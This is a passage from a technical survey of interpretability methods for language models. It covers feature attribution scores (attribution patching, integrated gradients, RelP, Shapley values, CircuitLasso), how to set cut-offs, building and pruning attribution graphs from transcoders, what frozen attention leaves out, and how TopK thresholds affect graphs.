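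The score depends on which other features move along the path. If only cᵢ moves, the average slope times the distance is the total change in m, so with enough points the score equals the single-ablation effect. Computing it this way is wasteful, because the ablation itself takes one forward pass. To save passes, a researcher can move all the features of a layer together. The score then measures each feature's share of the layer's joint effect instead.

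This may explain why reported compute requirements differ so much. Arora and colleagues ran integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B with 10 backward passes, while Zhang and Wang report about 25 GPU-days per task for models of that size. Such a gap would be expected if the second figure is for a method that treats every component separately.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the cost of attribution patching but changes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The score is

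score = (cᵢ − cᵢ′) × ∂m*/∂cᵢ

where m* is the output of a replacement model. This model computes the same values as the original on the given input, but its backward pass treats some of them as constants.

| Operation | What it computes | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the activation divided by a measure of its size | freeze the divisor |
| SiLU or GELU | x times a gate that depends on x | freeze the gate |
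| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | freeze the weights |
| Product in a gated MLP | u × v | halve the gradient to each factor |

Freezing the gate helps when the ordinary slope is misleading. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at x = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so gradient times change gives a score of zero. The gate's value is 0.22, so freezing it gives a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly the output at this x minus the output at x = 0.

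The half rule prevents double counting. If u = 2 and v = 3, the product is 6, and gradient times value gives 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 to each, so the scores add up to the product.

Because RelP freezes attention weights, its scores leave out any effect a feature has through changing which tokens the model attends to.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real ablations in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This was an extreme case, but RelP was also clearly better on MLP outputs and the residual stream in general, with smaller gains on attention outputs. Unlike attribution patching, RelP needs suitable rules for each architecture.

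### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to features, the method starts with all n features ablated and restores them one by one. Each feature gets the change in output at the moment of its return, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ m(S with i) − m(S) ]

S runs over every subset of the features other than i, and m(S) is the output with only the features in S restored. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

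Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features takes 2ⁿ forward passes, which is over a billion for 30 features, and no backward pass. Researchers therefore use approximations from the SHAP family of methods, or apply the formula to a simple function whose Shapley values are easier to calculate. For example, in a linear function with weights wᵢ, a feature's Shapley value is wᵢ times the difference between its coefficient and that coefficient's average.

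### When two features share an effect

These methods can disagree even on very simple functions. Take two features with coefficients a = b = 1, and use zero as the replacement for both. In the first function either feature suffices, and in the second both are necessary:

either suffices: min(1, a + b)

both needed: max(0, a + b − 1)

Each function equals 1 with both features present and 0 with both ablated, so the joint effect is 1 in both cases.

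| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores, either suffices | Scores, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | n + 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times change | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| RelP | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | N per feature | N per feature | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, features of one layer together | N | N | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
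| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the first function, removing feature a gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so its effect is 0, and the same is true of b. A description based on these scores would omit both features, although the output depends entirely on them. Moving one feature at a time along a path doesn't help, because while b stays at 1, min(1, a + 1) is 1 for every value of a from 0 to 1, so the slope is always zero. In the second function, removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the joint effect.

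When both features rise together from 0 to 1, the first function has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature until they reach 0.5, and then stays flat. The second is flat until 0.5 and then has a slope of 1. The average slope is 0.5 in both cases. Each feature's Shapley value is also 0.5 in both functions, because the feature restored first adds the full 1 in the first function, the feature restored last adds it in the second, and each feature comes first in half of the orders.

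Scores of 0.5 at least add up to the joint effect and keep the redundant pair on the list. But a reader who sees two scores of 0.5 cannot tell whether removing one feature would change nothing or eliminate the whole effect.

Restoring single features in the fully ablated run can distinguish the two cases. Each restoration adds 1 in the first function and 0 in the second, the reverse of the ablation results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for connections between model components in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They call the first case an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions sum. Ablation from the original run finds complete AND and ADDER gates, while restoration finds complete OR and ADDER gates. Connections that appear only under ablation therefore belong to AND gates, and those that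 appear only under restoration to OR gates.

The two searches must use comparable cut-offs, or an additive connection can pass one, fail the other, and get the wrong label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that were all necessary. Anyone who relies on a gradient score can approximate this check with little compute by taking a second gradient at the ablated input.

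### Sparse Feature Circuits and what later work changed

The usual procedure for turning these scores into a list of features comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Marks and colleagues inserted SAEs at the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature at each token position as a node, and did the same for each error term. They then scored every node, kept those whose absolute score exceeded a threshold, and scored the connections between them in a similar way.

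For sentences built from a template, they averaged the scores at each position. For ordinary text, where positions don't correspond, they summed each feature's scores over all tokens before averaging. When there was no twin input, they used zero as the replacement. Attribution patching was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients instead.

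The feature circuits explained most of the verb-agreement behaviour with fewer than 100 nodes, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The feature circuits' small size is less impressive given that the researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards and counted unlabelled error terms as nodes. They excluded earlier layers because the features there mostly respond to specific words and may not carry over to new sentences. Deleting the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance.

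Marks and colleagues also used such a list to improve a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They used their scores to select 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, many of them related to gender. Ablating these 55 raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 93.1%.

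Later work has mainly replaced the scoring method. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment with the same SAEs and found that RelP circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP gave the clearest improvement for neuron circuits. It slightly improved circuits of SAE features for the MLP outputs but not for the residual stream, so its main benefit for SAE features is speed.

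### Testing the scores by intervention

Researchers often look for relevant features without any of these methods. They collect many prompts and choose the features whose activity goes along with a behaviour, scoring them with correlations or a linear probe (a regression that predicts the output from feature activity). In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen tested whether such scores predict the effect of an intervention. They used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

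Among single-feature ablations that had an effect, gradient times change predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the probe read only the final token and the comparison counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about 30 to 37% of the selected features had an estimated effect that the probe missed, and almost all of these features were never active at the final token.

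The gap also has a more basic cause. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A regression on the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing the first number alone has no effect. Collecting more data from natural prompts can't reveal this, because the two numbers never differ in that data. The gradient can reveal it because it is computed from the network itself.

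Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance test ranked one feature first for this task, but ablating it barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results, although the researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results.

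They then used each method to choose up to ten features per task and ablated the whole set on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights. The gradient also did better on average than the importance test in three of the four models. This comparison was not part of the original plan, and Llama contributed few features to the main analyses. The gradient matched the effect of small changes almost perfectly, but it was off by more than half for most features when the researchers added five times a feature's maximum activation.

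The other study from October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), is less encouraging. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They computed SHAP scores for both, then changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

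Across 116 features, the SHAP scores had a rank correlation with the size of the effects of 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural probe. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero. With the neural probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times change agreed with one another much better, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between scoring methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

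These results are weaker evidence about Shapley values than they seem, because the scores explained the probes while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. A probe may use features that don't affect GPT-2's next-word prediction. Guo and colleagues took their gradients from the model's own output, which may be why those gradients matched interventions so much better. A description of one input should therefore be based on each feature's contribution to the model's output, rather than to the output of a classifier trained on the model's features.

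Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores for individual sentences with averages over 2,000 sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation with ablation effects on single sentences, for active features only.

| Probe | What the score should predict | Score for that sentence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | size of the effect | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Linear | direction of the effect | 0.14 | −0.31 |
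| Neural | size of the effect | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural | direction of the effect | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The individual scores were better at predicting direction, but mainly because the averages tended to point the wrong way. Their own correlations were weak.

In a final test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Contribution scores like SHAP's are thus worse at detecting that something is missing from an input than at finding what is there.

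### Regression instead of gradients

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose, needs no interventions or backward passes. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the features, and fits a regression:

minimise: prediction loss(y, AᵀZ) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of A)

Z contains the feature coefficients at one layer for all prompts, y is the output to explain, and A contains one weight per feature. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. A similar regression predicts each layer's features from those of an earlier layer. The result is one circuit for a whole dataset. To get scores for a single prompt, the researchers multiply each weight's absolute value by the feature's coefficient:

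score = |Aᵢ| × |cᵢ|

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso's accuracy on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using the models' own components as units. CircuitLasso made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 3.61 for attribution patching on connections and 2.98 for the version with integrated gradients. It took 16 seconds per circuit, while the others took 34 and 49 seconds respectively. RelP needs only as many passes as attribution patching, so CircuitLasso's speed advantage over it is probably closer to twofold than threefold. Yin and colleagues did not test RelP because they assumed it takes as long as integrated gradients.

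They repeated the experiment on professions and gender with SAE features. For Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and gave 81.5% accuracy after ablation, while the method of Marks and colleagues took 908 seconds and gave 77.1%. This shows that regression can find features worth removing from a classifier, but not that the regression weights measure causal effects.

The objection from Guo and colleagues' experiments applies here too, since the regression learns only from natural prompts. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. One of their circuits for GPT-2 small links a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They attribute this link to the two often occurring in the same sentences. The score for a single prompt does not solve this problem because it only rescales weights from the whole dataset. It also drops the sign,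 so it cannot show whether a feature supported or opposed the output. CircuitLasso is most useful for narrowing down a large set of candidates before testing them on the prompt in question.

### Setting the cut-off

To turn a ranking into a description, the researcher has to choose how many features to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the k features with the largest absolute scores, for a fixed k. Arora and colleagues did this for a range of k, which makes it easy to compare methods at the same description length. But the right k for a single prompt is hard to know in advance, because some answers depend on a few features and others on hundreds.

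A score threshold lets the description's length vary with the input, and it is easy to interpret because the scores are in the same units as the output. But the same threshold may not suit every prompt. A threshold of 0.1 is about 3% of a total effect of 3.5, but 20% of a total effect of 0.5. Small scores can also add up. If ten features score 0.3 each and a hundred score 0.02 each, a threshold of 0.1 keeps only the first ten, which account for 3 of the total 5. For this reason, it helps to report how much of the total score falls below the threshold.

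The third rule is to add features in order of score until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness, such as 0.8. This is the best default for a single input because the description's length then depends on the behaviour it is supposed to explain, although the choice of target can change that length considerably. The rule also takes little compute, since a binary search over 52,000 candidates finds a cut-off in about 16 checks of one forward pass each. Faithfulness does not always rise steadily as features are added, because some features suppress the output, so the researcher should also test a few sizes around the result.

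None of these rules can correct a bad ranking. If either of two features is enough on its own and both score zero, a threshold will exclude both, and a faithfulness target will add one only if it happens to come up among the other features that score zero. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a compromise for connections between components. Attribution patching first selects a large set of candidates, and a slower method then removes those the circuit doesn't need. This was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, with no loss of faithfulness. For features on a single prompt, the researcher can likewise start with a long list that includes features that score high in either the original or the ablated run, then remove them one at a time as long as faithfulness stays above the target.

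## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt with weighted edges, which show how the features affect one another. For example, the graph can show whether a feature for the word "digital" activates a feature for saying the letter D, or whether each influences the output separately. A ranked list of features can show that both score high, but not how they are related.

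Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the usual method for building an attribution graph in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with the token "DAG". The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds the same kind of graph for any model with trained transcoders.

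### Making the model linear on one prompt

The first step is to replace the output of every MLP with a transcoder's estimate of it, while the attention layers run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. They used cross-layer transcoders, and their largest one for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The original model completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but errors build up because each layer receives input that earlier errors have already changed.

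A model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original one. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, store its internal values and make three changes:

1. Each MLP output becomes the transcoder's output plus the stored error term.
2. The attention weights stay at their stored values, so each head always copies from the same tokens in the same proportions.
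3. The divisors in the normalisation steps stay at their stored values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference, so the outputs would match even if the transcoder had no features.

After these changes, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is addition and multiplication by constants, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to another.

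### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token position, the error terms, and the output tokens under study. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge = aₛ × (decoder of s) · J · (encoder of t)

Here aₛ is the source's coefficient and J is the frozen Jacobian, which describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's layer and token affects the residual stream at the target's layer and token when the MLP outputs, attention weights and divisors stay constant. It therefore covers every path through the residual stream and attention heads that does not pass through another MLP. With a cross-layer transcoder, the formula has one such term for each layer the source writes to before the target reads.

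Suppose a "digital" feature has a coefficient of 4 and a decoder vector of (2, 1). One attention head copies the feature's output to the last token with a weight of 0.5, and the normalisation divides it by 2, so J multiplies the decoder vector by 0.25 and gives (0.5, 0.25). If a "say D" feature has the encoder vector (2, −1), the dot product is 0.75 and the edge from "digital" to "say D" is 4 × 0.75 = 3. If an embedding adds 0.5, an error node adds −0.5 and the bias is −1, the raw score of "say D" is 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.

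An edge is calculated as gradient times change with zero as the replacement, except that the output is now the raw score of a later feature. Because the local replacement model is linear up to that score, the result is exact for this model, though not necessarily for the original one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to transformers that generate images. They point out that the raw score can be explained even when the feature is inactive and its coefficient is zero.

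One backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges, so compute grows with the number of targets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Mazur and colleagues start from one target feature, compute its incoming edges, and then repeatedly do the same for the features with the strongest connection to the target. They stop after at most 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Edges from unprocessed features go into additional error nodes.

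Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths than per-layer transcoders. For an analogy prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length from token to output of 2.3, compared with 3.7. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in layer 1. This made the graph much easier to read but removed a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

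### Measuring the share of the error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the local replacement model computes them. A path traced back to an error node therefore ends there.

To measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues first define a node's influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the target's incoming edges, so that each target's inputs add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of these normalised edges, the influences are the entries of

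A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, and each power of A covers the paths with that number of edges.

They then compute two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. It is unrelated to the ablation measure of the same name, and here a higher value is better.

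In a small graph, the output gets 0.75 of its input from one feature and 0.25 from an error node. The feature gets 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the replacement score is 0.45, and the other 0.55 of the influence starts at error nodes. The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's input, with a weight of 1 for the output and 0.75 for the feature, which gives (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 1.75 ≈ 0.69. Completeness is higher because it counts every edge from a non-error node, even when the path into that edge starts at an error node.

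For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were as follows.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence not traced to the prompt's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The share varies with the model and the prompt. *CLT-Forge* reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Ameisen and colleagues show a much worse case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features. An average hides such cases, so it's important to check the scores for the prompt in question. The scores also ignore the signs of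 edges, so two strong edges that cancel out count as two strong influences.

### Pruning the graph

The raw graph of even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. This usually reduces nodes about 10-fold and edges about 500-fold, and lowers completeness by about 20%. They chose both thresholds by hand to get graphs that a person can read.

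The next table gives their results for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Removed nodes count as errors here.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first few dozen nodes matter most for completeness. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises it by 0.12, while the last 99 add only 0.04.

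How much pruning shrinks a graph also depends on how the researcher counts nodes. In an image model, a feature may be active at hundreds of positions, so Mazur and colleagues first merge each feature's positions into one node. This reduces a typical graph for an image feature from about 10,000 nodes to between 900 and 1,000. Pruning then removes a little over half of the remaining nodes and nine tenths of the edges. Merging preserves each feature's total contribution, but it can hide that a feature contributes positively at some positions and negatively at others.

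### From nodes to a reading

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group nodes with the same role into supernodes. In the "DAG" graph, three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode.

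The final diagram shows three main paths, which start from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each of these activates features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, which then activate a "say DAG" feature and also raise the score of "DAG" directly. Other features that detect that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym begins with N also support the answer. The word "National" has very little influence.

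The researchers tested this reading by changing features in the original model. They reversed the sign of all the coefficients in one group and measured the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the diagram. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer until they multiplied its coefficient by −5. The "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" has six.

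Some of this agreement is almost guaranteed. The experiments kept the attention weights frozen, so changing a source feature affects a directly connected target through the same constants that gave the edge its weight. The test is informative because it checks whether the effect continues to later features and the output. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Making the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model also produced similar results one layer later, but the results diverged increasingly in deeper layers.

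The diagram is also much less complete than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues say their diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as the ones that detect a maths problem in an addition prompt. They did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain.

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Arora and colleagues traced with neurons, shows how large that gap can be. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study two-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, built a graph for the same question in Gemma 2 2B, which gives "Austin" a probability of 0.301. Their graph had 1,182 features after they first pruned it by influence. A published human interpretation of the prompt sorts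 21 features into five groups. Birardi and Paulo count only the grouped features as explained, so this interpretation has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Over two thirds of the influence from the prompt to the answer therefore passes outside the 21 features.

Birardi and Paulo wanted to automate the grouping, because a manual reading can take an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt. Their method tests each feature on four or five related prompts written by a language model. For instance, one feature is active on "is" in the original prompt. On the other prompts it is active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)" rather than a detector for "is". Features with the same role and name form a group.

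This put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Using over 20 times as many features should raise the scores, so the researchers also compared the groupings by intervention. In prompts about cities in 49 other states, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The model changed its answer to "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Random features never produced this change, and the most influential features, ungrouped, produced it for at most 6 states.

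The labels clearly select features with the right effect, but the test was lenient. A swap counted as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, and when the default strength failed, the researchers searched for one that worked. The method was also less successful on some other subjects: 72.8% of all possible swaps between states succeeded, but only 18.9% of swaps between painters did.

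*ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping for graphs of MLP neurons with RelP edges, and describes each group using its inputs and its effects on the output. Ameisen and colleagues had tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Yang and colleagues also used human experts, whose annotations they considered the most accurate option. Automatic groups are most useful when there are many prompts to compare. A single important prompt justifies reading the graph by hand and then checking how much influence passes outside the chosen groups.

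### What frozen attention leaves out

Like RelP, the graph treats attention weights as constants, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why "National" seems to matter so little in the "DAG" graph, since its main role may be to direct attention to the other words.

In other cases the graph leaves out the whole explanation. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", which is also the last word of the prompt.

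The same problem appeared in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the option "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Other experiments found three features that are active on correct options and crucial to the choice, but the graph omits them because they affect the answer through the attention weights. The completeness and replacement scores cover only the computation that happens after the attention weights are fixed, so a graph can score well even if it omits the main step.

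Attention can in principle be explained in the same way. An attention score is the dot product of a vector computed from one token and a vector computed from another. Both are linear functions of a sum of features once the normalisation is frozen, so the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. This is difficult in practice because there are so many terms. If 100 features are active at each token, a single head has 10,000 terms for every two tokens. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, in which case the terms of one head would be misleading on their own. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training sparse replacements for attention layers, as others have done for MLPs.

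Later tools have only partly addressed this. *CLT-Forge* still freezes attention when it computes graphs. Its developers describe attention attribution as an important next step, citing Kamath and colleagues (2025), and plan to adopt an approach by Draye and colleagues. Birardi and Paulo freeze attention to build the graph but let it change during their interventions, so their tests can detect effects that pass through attention, although the graph still doesn't explain them. Until the tools improve, it helps to check whether the prompt's difficulty lies in choosing which earlier tokens to attend to, as with multiple-choice questions or repeated names. If it does, the graph is likely to miss how the model makes that choice.

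### Features just below the cutoff

Attribution graphs normally contain only active features, but inactive ones can also matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so an explanation of why the model answers a question must include these inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at every feature that was active on either prompt. They also suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would activate.

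In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li measures how common such features are. He uses graphs between TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small models, with the same product of encoder, Jacobian and decoder as the edge weight. He defines a feature's margin as the distance its raw score has to move before the feature becomes active or inactive, assuming the scores are positive:

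margin of an active feature = its raw score − the highest inactive score

margin of an inactive feature = its raw score − the lowest active score

Li took five public pairs of SAEs for versions of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and set one active feature in the earlier layer to zero. This changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing that feature's coefficient by only 10% still changed the active set in 19 to 25% of cases, because many scores are close to the cutoff. The nearest inactive feature typically fell short of it by only 0.008 to 0.018 in residual stream units.

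When a feature's raw score crosses the cutoff, its coefficient jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff, or drops from there to zero, so the coefficient changes far more than the score. When the selection changed, these features accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in coefficients. With ReLU SAEs they accounted for 5%, because a ReLU coefficient rises gradually from zero.

The standard graph misses these jumps because it adds the predicted changes only to features that were already active. Li's margin graph adds them to the raw scores of all features and then applies the TopK rule again:

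standard graph: new coefficients = old coefficients + predicted changes, for the old active features only

margin graph: new coefficients = TopK(old raw scores + predicted changes)

For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, selecting again reduced the median error in the predicted change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. On SAEs that Li trained himself, the error fell from 0.842 to 0.050. Most of the improvement came from the new selection. When Li used predictions for all features but kept the old cutoff, the error for the public pair was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph (both figures also include milder interventions). The remaining error comes from curvature in the model between the two layers and grows with the size of the intervention. When Li removed 16 features at once from the public pair, the margin graph was slightly worse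 than the standard one.

Li then tested whether more accurate coefficients also predict the model's output better, using 4,893 interventions on the same pair for subject-verb agreement. He wrote each graph's predicted coefficients into the model at the later layer, kept the error term from before the intervention, and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the real one. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. The margin graph had the more accurate coefficients, but it did worse than predicting no change, which gave an error of 0.237.

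Both results can hold because the SAE's error term changes too. For example, suppose a TopK SAE keeps one of two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each feature's raw score is its dot product with the activation. If the activation is (1.00, 0.45), the scores are 1.00 and 0.96, so the SAE keeps f₁ and the error term is (0, 0.45). If an intervention in the earlier layer changes the activation slightly, to (0.96, 0.53), the scores become 0.96 and 1.00, and f₂ replaces f₁.

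| | Coefficients of f₁ and f₂ | Features plus old error term | True activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 1.00 and 0 | (1.00, 0.45) | (1.00, 0.45) |
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.96 and 0 | (0.96, 0.45) | (0.96, 0.53) |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0 and 1.00 | (0.60, 1.25) | (0.96, 0.53) |

The margin graph predicts both coefficients exactly, while the standard graph predicts the wrong active feature. But exchanging f₁ for f₂ changes the sum of the features by (−0.40, 0.80), ten times the activation's real change of (−0.04, 0.08). In the real model, the error term also changes by (0.36, −0.72), which cancels the excess. If the error term is kept at its old value, the excess remains and the correct coefficients produce the wrong activation. The standard graph avoids this problem because it does not include the exchange.

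The effect is smaller in Li's SAEs but has the same cause. In the public pairs, the features that crossed the cutoff typically changed the rebuilt activation by 1.25 to 1.72 times the actual change in the whole activation. So the margin graph is better for learning which features an intervention turns on or off, and the standard graph is better for estimating the effect on the output, at least on this one task and pair of layers.

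A feature just below the cutoff can respond to the input almost as strongly as one that made the list. In the toy example, f₁ scores 1.00 and f₂ scores 0.96, but the graph includes f₁ and omits f₂. The activation supports the concepts behind both features almost equally, but a reader might conclude that the model used the one behind f₁ and not the one behind f₂. The reader would also expect removing a feature in the earlier layer to weaken the later features on the list, but in most of Li's cases at least one other feature also became active or inactive.

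These missing features also help explain why graphs from different dictionaries disagree. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds and tried to rebuild one graph from another by writing each feature as a combination of the other SAE's features. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, when he could use all of the second SAE's features, but only 47% when he could use just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the difference, while adding back a random 10% made up 11%. Two graphs can therefore look quite different even when their SAEs contain much of the same information, because each SAE leaves a different part of it just below the cutoff.

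Li studied SAEs on two small models, and nobody has yet shown that the transcoder graphs of larger models are equally sensitive. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues likely have the same problem, because they use JumpReLU, which also makes a coefficient jump when the score crosses a threshold. How often this happens would depend on how many scores are close to their thresholds.

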